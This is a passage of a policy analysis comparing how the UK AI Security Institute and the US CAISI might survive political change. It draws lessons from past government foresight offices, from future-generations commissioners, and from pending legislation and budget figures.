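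If that is right, central offices should have more influence but close sooner, and their closures should tend to come when leaders change. The evidence from three foresight offices at the centre of government is mixed.

### The Central Policy Review Staff

Edward Heath, a Conservative prime minister, set up the Central Policy Review Staff in the Cabinet Office in 1971. According to the magazine The Critic, it followed from a 1970 white paper that promised better policy analysis, and its work included horizon scanning to give ministers time to think about problems in advance. It was near the prime minister but advised the whole cabinet, so it was not his own staff. Ministers took less interest than its founders had hoped, and it came to rely on the prime minister's support more than it wanted.

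The staff did not depend on Heath personally. After he lost office in 1974, it served two Labour prime ministers and then Margaret Thatcher. She closed it in June 1983, within weeks of winning re-election, although she and Heath were both Conservatives.

Her public reason for closing the CPRS was that others in government now did similar work. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1983), the official report of Parliament, she said departments had built up their own long-term planning units, the Cabinet Office secretariat was doing more to prepare issues for ministers, and she now had a policy unit in her own office. Her private papers point to a further reason. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013), a catalogue entry for the file on the closure, lists the prime minister's "dissatisfaction with CPRS" among its subjects.

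In a 1982 paper, the staff set out options for replacing free healthcare with private insurance and charging for education. According to The Sunday Post, ministers revolted and thought they had killed the proposals, but Thatcher secretly continued to pursue them. The paper probably hurt the staff's standing with the ministers it was supposed to serve, but it is unclear whether it contributed to the closure, since Thatcher evidently liked some of the ideas.

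The Central Policy Review Staff cost about £1.1 million in its last full year. Thatcher later told Parliament that closing it had saved this whole amount, but according to figures in the same answer (Hansard, 1988), spending on her own policy unit rose from about £94,000 in 1982–83 to £311,000 in 1987–88. Combined spending on the two therefore fell by about three-quarters in cash terms, and all that remained went to a unit that worked only for her. The Independent's *A powerful fiefdom* also says the policy unit's influence grew after the closure. The review staff worked closely enough with the prime minister to depend on her support, but other advisers were closer to her.

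### The Strategy Unit and Singapore's futures centre

Tony Blair formed the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit in 2002 by merging smaller units. It sat in the Cabinet Office and reported to him through the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. Small teams of officials and outside specialists worked for months on a single subject, and some of their reports became policy directly. For example, the unit produced the government's 2004 strategy on alcohol in England. Its first director, Geoff Mulgan, also ran policy in Blair's own office for a time, which gave the unit access to the prime minister that few foresight offices have had.

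The unit continued when Gordon Brown replaced Blair in 2007, but the coalition closed it in 2010. The new government wanted savings and had little attachment to staff who had spent eight years on Labour's programme. In 2011 Number 10 set up a new policy unit staffed largely by officials, so the coalition evidently still wanted some of the work done.

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has had the easiest history of the three. The government created it in the prime minister's office in 2009, building on scenario work that the defence ministry began in the 1980s. The centre is now part of the Strategy Group, which coordinates planning across ministries, and it reports through senior officials. It scans for emerging issues, helps with national scenarios and trains civil servants in foresight methods. Its influence is hard to trace because much of its work stays inside government, but ministries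 have used the national scenarios in their planning.

The centre survived the change of prime minister in 2024, when Lawrence Wong succeeded Lee Hsien Loong. However, the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no incoming government has had reason to treat the centre as its opponents' project. The reporting line through officials is a weaker explanation for its survival, because the Strategy Unit had one too. Singapore's experience shows that a central office can last under stable party rule, but not how one would fare in London or Washington, where the governing party changes.

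### Whether central offices close sooner

Five of the fifteen foresight bodies in the earlier table sat in a prime minister's office, a cabinet office or the cabinet itself, at least to begin with. They are the three above, Sweden's futures secretariat and its minister for the future. Four of the five ended, in 53 years of combined existence. The other ten bodies had six endings in 213 years. The yearly hazards are

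central bodies: 4 ÷ 53 = 0.075

other bodies: 6 ÷ 213 = 0.028

Central bodies ended at more than twice the rate of the others. But if placement made no difference, chance alone would still put at least four of the ten endings among the central bodies about one time in eight. The result also depends on how one body is classified. The Dutch WRR, an independent council attached to the prime minister's ministry, has lasted 54 years. If it counts as central, the two rates are nearly equal, at 3.7 and 3.8 per cent.

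The timing of the closures suggests that closeness to the leader leaves an office vulnerable to whoever is in charge at the time, including a leader who once liked it, more than it ties the office to its founder. Incoming governments closed only one of the four central bodies that ended, the Strategy Unit. Thatcher had been prime minister for four years when she closed the Central Policy Review Staff, and Stefan Löfven ended a ministerial post he had created himself.

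Of the fifteen offices, only the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sat inside a line department. Andrew Marshall directed it for more than four decades, advising successive defence secretaries under presidents of both parties. A defence secretary closed it in 2025. Being inside a department can keep an office from drawing a president's attention, but it does not protect the office from the department's own head.

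### AISI's move to the centre of British government

Until July 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the kind of placement that is supposed to protect an institute. When Burnham abolished DSIT, AISI needed a new parent, even though nobody in government had proposed closing it.

Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords that AISI would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. In mid-November, AISI's page on the government website described it as part of the Cabinet Office. Either way, AISI moved from a specialist department to the organisation that serves the prime minister.

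The institute now sits alongside a new AI Taskforce with a different purpose. *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a government press release of 24 July, gives the Taskforce the job of transforming public services, promoting growth and leading on the use of AI across the public sector. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce itself reports to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

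The arrangement partly reverses the 2023 decision to separate AISI from the original taskforce's work on public services and British AI capabilities. AISI's staff now work beside people with very similar responsibilities in both areas. This could help officials who want to put a model into a benefits office, since they can ask evaluators about its weaknesses first. It could also put pressure on the evaluators, because a bad result might delay something the Taskforce has promised the prime minister. There is no public evidence of either yet.

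For nearly a year before the move, while AISI was still in a line department, it had access to the prime minister through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung. Keir Starmer appointed her as his adviser on AI in August 2025. She reported to both him and the science secretary and divided her time between her roles, according to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

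Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Her new posts keep the two bodies connected and give the Taskforce some advice on security, which its founding remit barely mentioned. But none of AISI's full-time leaders now serves as the prime minister's adviser, and the government named no successor when it announced her departure.

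### Objections to the British reorganisation

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, objected to abolishing DSIT before the government had confirmed its plans. Such reorganisations "basically distract departments for a year", he wrote in an X post quoted by Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). He thought DSIT an odd target because it was visibly producing results, among which he listed AISI. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, called abolition "a big mistake" that would use up the time of the most senior technology officials. Both men were defending the department, and neither argued in those posts that AISI should be kept away from the prime minister.

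The Institute for Government's objection more directly challenges the supposed benefits of sitting at the centre of government. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital plans, whereas Narayan now works across two departments. Neither hosts the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services and struggled to change other departments when it sat in the Cabinet Office. That precedent seriously weakens the assumption that being close to the prime minister brings authority. Dunlop conceded, though, that DSIT had also lacked clout at first.

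The government replied that AI now affects every department. Baroness Anderson told peers that "we should not see science and technology as an isolated issue", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. Her colleague Angela Smith said that the scale of AI advances required a "strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", as Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reports. This is a reasonable case for moving AI policy and adoption, but a weaker one for moving an institute that tests models. Leaving the institute in DSIT was no longer an option, however.

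City AM also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the idea began in the Cabinet Office, which had lost its digital teams to DSIT in 2024. Number 10 and DSIT declined to comment. If the account is right, an old dispute between departments was part of the motive, and AISI moved because of where the boundaries between them were drawn.

Others were undecided. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* took Narayan's seat at cabinet as a sign that AI had become a priority, but found the division of work between ministers unclear. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, saw merit in spreading the subject across government. But she complained in a letter that, two weeks after the announcement, ministers had still not explained where DSIT's civil servants would go (reported in Times Higher Education,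 *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, 2026).

It is too early to check Hogarth's prediction of a lost year, but AISI is still active. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that the institute would work with the culture ministry, which now handles cyber policy, and the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. He also said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Testing had been interrupted because the Trump administration blocked foreign testing bodies from such models, which no reorganisation of the British government could have prevented.

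### CAISI between NIST and the White House

Formally, CAISI is much further from its head of government than AISI is. Its director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, who reports to the president. Arvind Raman has been director of both CAISI and NIST since July.

Those layers have not protected CAISI much. In February 2025 the centre was in danger because it belonged to NIST, and the administration planned to dismiss NIST's recent hires. In April 2026 the White House reportedly bypassed both NIST and the Commerce Department to remove Collin Burns. A technical agency can protect an office that nobody powerful cares about, but by then AI testing had become too important for NIST to protect CAISI in that way.

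The formal position and the reported one have since diverged. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, relayed a report of 12 October by the technology news site The Information about who really manages the centre. The main claims rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Who says so |
|---|---|
| CAISI is part of NIST, whose director is also its acting director | The government, publicly |
| Around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI | One unnamed senior Commerce official, in The Information |
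| Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House | One unnamed White House official, in The Information |
| CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, in the Associated Press report of 8 November |
| Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton | Trump, publicly |

The three people from CAISI, whom the report did not name, were to work under two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the White House official, poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the president's decisions on AI. CNA said neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could immediately be reached for comment.

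The Associated Press story makes the general picture more believable because its sources were former officials, while The Information's appear to have been current officials. But it does not establish that any of the three people had moved. When the AP asked the White House about CAISI, the White House avoided its specific questions and talked about the Super Intelligence Force, according to ABC News.

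### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* lists three other members: the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office, and research and engineering at the Pentagon. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of these six comes from the Commerce Department.

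The Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, religious groups and the public. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relies on Reuters for the timetable, says the Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government. If the period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027. The Force is also expected to examine how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents, a subject close to that of the guidance on AI agents that CAISI helped issue in the month of the announcement.

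The Force could therefore become the main user of CAISI's work. It has senior members and a deadline but no announced laboratory, and CAISI has people who can test the systems. The Force could also sideline CAISI, as Thatcher's policy unit sidelined the Central Policy Review Staff, by giving the president a closer source of advice so that he does not need to read the specialists' papers.

### More prominence or less independence

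Supporters of the White House link hope that it will bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible. If Transformer's account is right, the centre had only a peripheral part in the June decisions on Anthropic's models, and officials who sit near Kratsios would at least know that such a decision was coming. But the same episode suggests that White House management is not enough. According to The Information's source, Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited to help run CAISI about two months earlier, and others still made the decisions without it.

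Critics expect the centre to become less independent. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The worry applies to testing in particular, because a White House that wants American AI companies to succeed has a reason to soften a bad result about one of them, and readers outside government could not tell whether it had. In August, about four months after the reported invitation to co-manage the centre, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its test reports, according to ABC News. This sequence fits the critics' account, but the date of the invitation comes from one anonymous source, and the White House could have restricted publication without changing who the centre reports to.

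Both readings can be true at once. Officials might tell the president exactly what a test found and keep the result from everyone else. CAISI would then have more influence in private, but outsiders would be unable to check its work.

### Advice at the centre, specialists elsewhere

The trade-off between access and shelter holds only in part. Being close to the centre of government creates opportunities for access, as Mulgan's and Leung's double roles suggest, but the Government Digital Service had trouble turning its central position into authority over other departments. Distance protects mainly while leaders are indifferent. It did not save Burns's job, and a line department can disappear, as DSIT did.

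Some members of Congress want to move CAISI out of NIST. A less drastic option is to have a few people advise the head of government while the evaluators work for a technical agency. Britain had something like this from August 2025 to July 2026, with Leung in Number 10 and AISI's other staff in DSIT. This gave the institute access without a reorganisation, but much of the link depended on one person.

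The reported American plan looks similar but would be riskier. Leung advised the prime minister as one of the institute's own leaders, whereas Kratsios and Cairncross would manage three of CAISI's leaders from outside. The evaluators still at NIST would report formally to Raman and informally to the White House. If Raman and the White House disagreed about which model to test or whether to release a result, the staff would have to guess whose instructions to follow. Losing three senior people to another building would also matter more at a centre with a $10 million budget than in a large agency.

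British intelligence has worked with a similar division for decades. The Joint Intelligence Committee sits in the Cabinet Office and writes assessments for the prime minister, while GCHQ and the other agencies employ the people who collect most of the material. Despite this separation, Blair's government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons in 2002 that left out important caveats in the committee's assessments. Lord Butler's review two years later recommended a chairman who was clearly beyond influence, and probably in the last job of his career. The specialists worked for separate agencies, but that gave them little control over how the centre presented their findings.

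An institute can therefore report to the centre of government while another organisation employs its technical staff, provided that employer controls the test methods and approves the wording of results. The centre can choose the questions and see the answers first. CAISI could adopt this rule without leaving NIST, because its evaluators still formally have a separate employer. AISI would find it harder, because the organisation that employs its staff now also reports to the prime minister.

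## What a law and a budget line protect

A legislature can specify in law who controls the wording of test results, or a government can leave this to custom. Some members of Congress want an act for CAISI, and British ministers once planned one that would also have changed AISI's status. An act can set several features of an office, but a government that dislikes the office can get around each one.

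| What an act can fix | How a government can still empty the office |
|---|---|
| Existence | Repeal the act, or leave the office without staff |
| Duties | Do the minimum that counts as carrying them out |
| Appointment and dismissal of the head | Leave the post vacant, or change the law to end a term early |
| Publication | Classify, delay or shorten reports, or use a clause that merely permits publication |
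| Powers | Ignore requests that no court will enforce |
| Money | Provide less than the act allows, or nothing |

Losing only the last of these was enough to close the Office of Technology Assessment. The histories of three bodies set up to speak for future generations provide evidence about the others.

### Israel: a post left vacant

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, amended the law governing it to create a Commission for Future Generations. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, served as commissioner for five years. He could ask ministries for information and comment on bills in most fields other than defence and foreign affairs, and committees had to give him time to prepare his opinion. Members could ignore his opinion, but his request for more time near the end of a session could delay or stop a bill.

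Knesset members came to resent the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset chose no successor. The law was still in force, so the commission kept its duties and powers but had no commissioner to use them. Leaving the post empty was easier for members than repealing the law, because nobody had to propose abolishing the office or vote publicly to do so.

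A clause keeping the outgoing commissioner in post until a successor took over would have made it harder to let the post fall vacant by doing nothing. It would not have helped if Shoham had wanted to leave, and members who disliked him could still have repealed the law.

### Hungary: a new law and a smaller office

Hungary's parliament passed a law in 2007 creating an ombudsman for future generations, and in 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term. He could investigate complaints about the environment, obtain documents, take part in court cases and comment on draft laws. His election required the votes of two-thirds of the members, which normally forces parties to agree on a candidate and makes it hard to install a loyalist.

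In 2010 Fidesz and its smaller ally, the Christian Democrats, together won two-thirds of the seats, enough to adopt a new constitution the next year without votes from other parties. A new act then merged the ombudsmen for civil rights, minorities and future generations into a single office from January 2012. The merger ended Fülöp's term as an independent commissioner more than two years early. A deputy took over the work on future generations. The deputy can watch for problems and propose action, but the general ombudsman decides whether to open a case.

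Hungary's data protection commissioner also lost his post in the same reorganisation before his term was up. An EU directive required his office to be independent, and in 2014, more than two years after he had left, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by removing him early. Fülöp had no such protection, because no EU law required an ombudsman for future generations. Britain and the United States have no treaty obligation to keep an AI institute either, so their legislatures could undo any protection they gave one.

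### Wales: an act that other bodies have to use

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh ministers to appoint a commissioner, who serves for seven years. Sophie Howe took office in 2016 and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023, so the Welsh post has survived its first change of commissioner, the point at which the Israeli post failed.

The commissioner can review how a public body plans for the long term and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same goal. The commissioner can't fine anyone or overturn a decision.

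Much of the act concerns organisations other than the commissioner's office. More than forty public bodies, including councils, health boards and the ministers, have to set long-term objectives and report on them, and the Auditor General checks how they do it. Closing the commissioner's office would leave these bodies with legal duties and no official source of advice on how to meet them. The Welsh commissioner also helps public bodies do work they already have, whereas the Israeli commission mostly gave members of the Knesset extra work.

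The Welsh record is still fairly weak evidence that a statute protects an office. Labour ministers wrote the act, and Labour led the Welsh government throughout the commissioner's first decade, so the office did not face a government led by another party in that time. Ministers also set its budget and could shrink the office without amending the act.

### H.R. 9363

Congress had not passed any law on CAISI by early December 2026. Three proposals would create one:

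| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber | House | House | Senate |
| Placement | NIST | Department of Commerce, with no mention of NIST as host | NIST |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No sum in the sponsors' summary |
| Protection against dismissal of the director | None | None | None in the summary |
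| Publication | Director may publish test results | Summaries of outside audits required | No rule on test results in the summary |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years | None in the summary |
| Position | Approved by committee, June 2026 | Split into separate bills | Reintroduced, February 2026 |

H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), has gone furthest. Its text of 16 June would give CAISI a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, remains in the table of contents. If the bill became law, only Congress could change the legal name. Officials could still use another in public, as the Pentagon has done since President Trump let it call itself the Department of War.

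The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up the centre and three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. The director would have no fixed term, and the secretary could dismiss him without giving a reason, so the bill would not have kept Collin Burns in the job. It also sets no consequence for missing the three-month deadline, so an acting director could still run the centre for as long as one has now.

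Adding protection against dismissal might not be enough. In 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the heads of two federal agencies, ruling that the president must be able to remove them. CAISI's director would be a more junior official, and older rulings give Congress more room to protect such officials, but a president who wanted to remove the director could still reasonably expect to win in court.

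The bill does respond to CAISI's absence from important decisions. The president's staff would have to include the director in any interagency process they convene on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. That could have brought CAISI into the discussions in June 2026, when the administration was deciding on export controls for Anthropic's models. However, Transformer describes those decisions as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, and the bill wouldn't require the director's inclusion if the president settled a matter by telephone, without an interagency process.

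The director "may" release evaluations when he thinks it appropriate. This wording is stronger than it looks because it gives the choice to the director rather than the White House, which reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. But the secretary can dismiss the director at will, so the director is unlikely to publish against the administration's wishes. Information from a developer could be made public only with the developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

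CAISI would get no power to make or enforce rules. Testing would continue under voluntary agreements, and the commerce secretary would have to report to Congress each year on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages. Those reports could at least help Congress notice slow neglect, such as a falling budget or a growing number of vacancies.

Obernolte first presented his plan as a way to give CAISI a "long-term mission", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, but the June text would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it by 3 January 2027, it would lapse by early January 2032, about three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorises money. The centre could continue after that without a law, as CAISI does today.

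The study on moving CAISI is also optional. Under the bill, the secretary "may" examine whether to transfer the centre to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reported that some members had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State instead, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with careful testing. The study would not have to consider those departments.

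### The argument over $20 million

The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire outside normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

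Transformer gives a more procedural reason for the sum, which is that a House rule kept the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the members who control appropriations. It also reports that no one formally introduced the larger amendments, but Roll Call, which covered the session, reports that Obernolte offered them. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but feared that a higher figure could hold up the bill.

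A month later the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he explained that people who can test models could easily earn more in industry. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. CAISI's budget didn't rise, despite support in both parties and the White House.

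### The Great American AI Act draft

The larger proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June. It would give CAISI 27 duties, from testing foreign models to keeping a list of occupations that need training in AI. Having so many duties leaves each one poorly protected, because a secretary short of money could fund the occupations list and neglect the testing.

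Licensing private organisations to audit AI developers would change CAISI's position more than its other proposed duties. The auditors would check developers' compliance and their plans for preventing catastrophes. CAISI could suspend or revoke an auditor's licence, and refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. Transformer notes that the draft would require developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

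This would give CAISI some of the protection the Welsh commissioner has. Developers would need licensed auditors to comply with the law, and auditors would need licences from CAISI, so closing the centre would disrupt businesses that have lawyers and lobbyists.

The draft also offers the best protection against what ended OTA, the loss of its appropriation. CAISI could charge fees to auditors and to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and could spend the proceeds even in a year when Congress gave it nothing. The fees could not exceed the cost of the work, and CAISI would have to set them through a formal rule-making process, which takes time. An institute that depended on fees would also have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies that pay them.

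All of this would expire after three years, sooner than the protection in H.R. 9363. A president hostile to CAISI could let the section expire without having to persuade Congress to repeal it.

### The Senate bill

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have their own bill. Their summary, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), describes a centre at NIST that would write voluntary standards and develop benchmarks and evaluations. Related programmes would build test facilities with the national laboratories and award prizes for research.

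The sponsors adapted the bill to Trump's AI plan and to CAISI's change of name in 2025, which probably makes it easier for Republicans to support. But bills of this kind tend to write into law whatever the current administration already wants the office to do. The bill would establish CAISI in law, but no provision described in the summary would help it resist the next change of direction.

### What happens when Congress ends

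None of the 11 bills made from the Great American AI Act draft had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). At the time, Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that on 24 November he still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress opens on 3 January.

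The safety rules for developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) dates the bill to 23 July and lists independent audits and incident reports among its requirements. Its sponsors have since disagreed over how far it should override state laws. The original version would stop states from adding their own obligations in those areas. A revised outline that Trahan published on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

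The sponsors of any bill that lapses on 3 January will have to reintroduce it under a new number. If H.R. 9363 lapses, the committee's unanimous vote for it will have no formal effect. Both approaches have already lapsed once. In 2024, House and Senate committees approved earlier bills to put the American institute into law, and both bills lapsed in January 2025. The main section of H.R. 9363 still has the title of the House bill that failed.

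In January, Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports interest in frontier safety bills in both parties but says their scope and timing are uncertain under a divided government. A bill limited to CAISI may have better prospects than a broad one because it isn't part of the dispute over state laws. Attaching it to a broad bill would bring more money but also more opponents.

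CAISI's funding has an earlier deadline than its legislation. Temporary funding for the federal government runs out on 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). By late October the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills for the 2027 fiscal year, but not the one that funds NIST. Another temporary measure would probably keep CAISI at about last year's level, since such measures usually continue existing spending. If Congress passes nothing, most of CAISI's staff could have to stop work, and a statute would not prevent that.

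### AISI's position in British law

AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence. Civil servants appoint its staff under ordinary employment rules, with some flexibility on pay. Ministers decide its tasks and could close it, merge it or halve it without asking Parliament.

Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek to legislate. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill, and Burnham announced no new powers for AISI when he appeared before MPs in November.

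Parliament has asked for legislation too. In May 2024 the Commons science and technology committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate on AI, and to name any developer that had refused the institute pre-release access to a model. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI authority. It passed the Lords but fell when the 2024 election was called, and he reintroduced it in 2025. Bills by individual members seldom become law without government support.

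A frontier AI bill might not protect AISI. Ministers could give the power to demand models to an existing regulator, or to a new authority like the one Lord Holmes proposed, and leave the institute as a technical adviser. Kyle's plan would have given AISI both a firmer status and assured access to models, but it did not go ahead.

A British statute would also be easier to undo than an American one, because a government with a Commons majority can usually repeal the laws it wants to. The coalition made this even easier with the Public Bodies Act 2011, which let ministers abolish a long list of statutory bodies by order. One was the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, an advisory body that Parliament created by an act of 2007 and that closed in 2013. An act for AISI would still force ministers to explain themselves in Parliament before closing it, which they don't have to do now.

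### Comparing the two budgets

AISI's website has listed its budget as £66 million a year. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Roll Call describes the sum as "up to" $10 million, so NIST could spend less.

Published comparisons of CAISI's funding with that of its British counterpart, AISI, vary. ABC News put AISI's funding at about eight times CAISI's, Transformer put it at almost six times, and some comparisons put it as high as ten times. Most of the variation in these ratios comes from a $10 million loan to CAISI from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. Transformer's figure includes the loan, which adds $5 million a year when spread over two years.

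| Basis | AISI | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only, at $1.24 to the pound | $82 million | $10 million | 8.2 |
| Appropriation only, at $1.33 to the pound | $88 million | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Appropriation and half the loan, at $1.33 to the pound | $88 million | $15 million | 5.9 |

The first exchange rate is typical of early 2025 and the second of later that year. The exchange rate can't explain a ratio of ten, which at $1.33 would require a British budget of about £75 million. That ratio probably comes from using a different year's British figure. The £100 million that launched the original taskforce in 2023, for example, was start-up money rather than an annual budget. The two countries' financial years also begin six months apart, so their figures for "2026" cover different periods.

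The ratio of about nine is more useful for judging durability, because a loan runs out and agencies normally have to repay at least part of it. The ratio of six better describes what CAISI can spend now. Neither ratio includes AISI's time on publicly funded supercomputers or the help CAISI gets from NIST's laboratories and other agencies. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so AISI has up to twice as much money per employee.

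If Congress appropriated the full $20 million in H.R. 9363, AISI would still have more than four times as much as CAISI. The $100 million in the other draft would put CAISI slightly ahead.

AISI's budget is larger than CAISI's but has no more legal protection. Parliament votes money to whole departments, so ministers can cut AISI's share without a separate vote, whereas members of Congress can see and defend CAISI's $10 million. The Cabinet Office's budget must now cover AISI and the AI Taskforce, and both will ask the same ministers for money at the next spending round.

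## Whether technical results protect an office better than advice

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a statute or a protected budget, so each depends on continued support from people in power. Their technical output may help protect them, because a government may be more reluctant to close an office whose test results or software other people use than one that writes scenarios.

### How technical work could help

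An engineer who doubts a test result can repeat the test, which isn't possible with a foresight scenario. An office accused of bias can therefore point its critics to a result they can reproduce. If reproducibility protects offices, they should win disputes with politicians when outside experts have confirmed their findings. A case in which a politician overrode a confirmed finding would be evidence against this idea.

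Users may also come to depend on an office. A company that runs its tests on an institute's software has a reason to object if a minister proposes to close the institute. This protection fails if users can keep the software without the institute, or if their objections don't change the minister's mind.

Specialist skills may also protect an office. Few people can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, and an office that dismisses them can't easily hire them back. But this will deter cuts only if the government knows what it would lose and cares about it. Deep cuts to a specialist staff that led to a predictable loss of expertise would suggest that this protection is weak.

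The last argument is about timing. Some reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came too late for the decisions they concerned. A model test that takes weeks is more likely to reach officials while they can still use it. This argument would be weaker if test results regularly appeared after a newer model had replaced the one tested, or if timely results did not help the office's standing.

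### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The closest comparison comes from 2025, when the Trump administration closed two foresight offices and kept CAISI. One, the Office of Net Assessment, compared American military strength with that of other countries, mostly in classified studies looking 20 to 30 years ahead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed on 13 March. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), he moved its civilian staff to other Pentagon jobs, sent its military staff back to their services and ended its research contracts. He gave his deputy 30 days to plan a rebuilt office that matched Hegseth's priorities.

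The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office at a lower rank, and its budget is now smaller. The Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026), a list of senior posts dated 24 June, still lists the director's post under "Former and Disestablished Positions" and shows no director after the closure. That section also includes posts that have lost rank, so the list is consistent with the Post's report.

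The Pentagon said publicly that it closed the office to concentrate on the most pressing security problems. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had given Hegseth another reason five weeks earlier, when he accused the office of wasting money and asked for a list of the net assessments it had produced since 2007. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, argues that the closure was at least partly political, citing a Pentagon post about the "Russian collusion hoax". The office had given research contracts to Stefan Halper, an academic who was an FBI informant during the inquiry into Trump's 2016 campaign.

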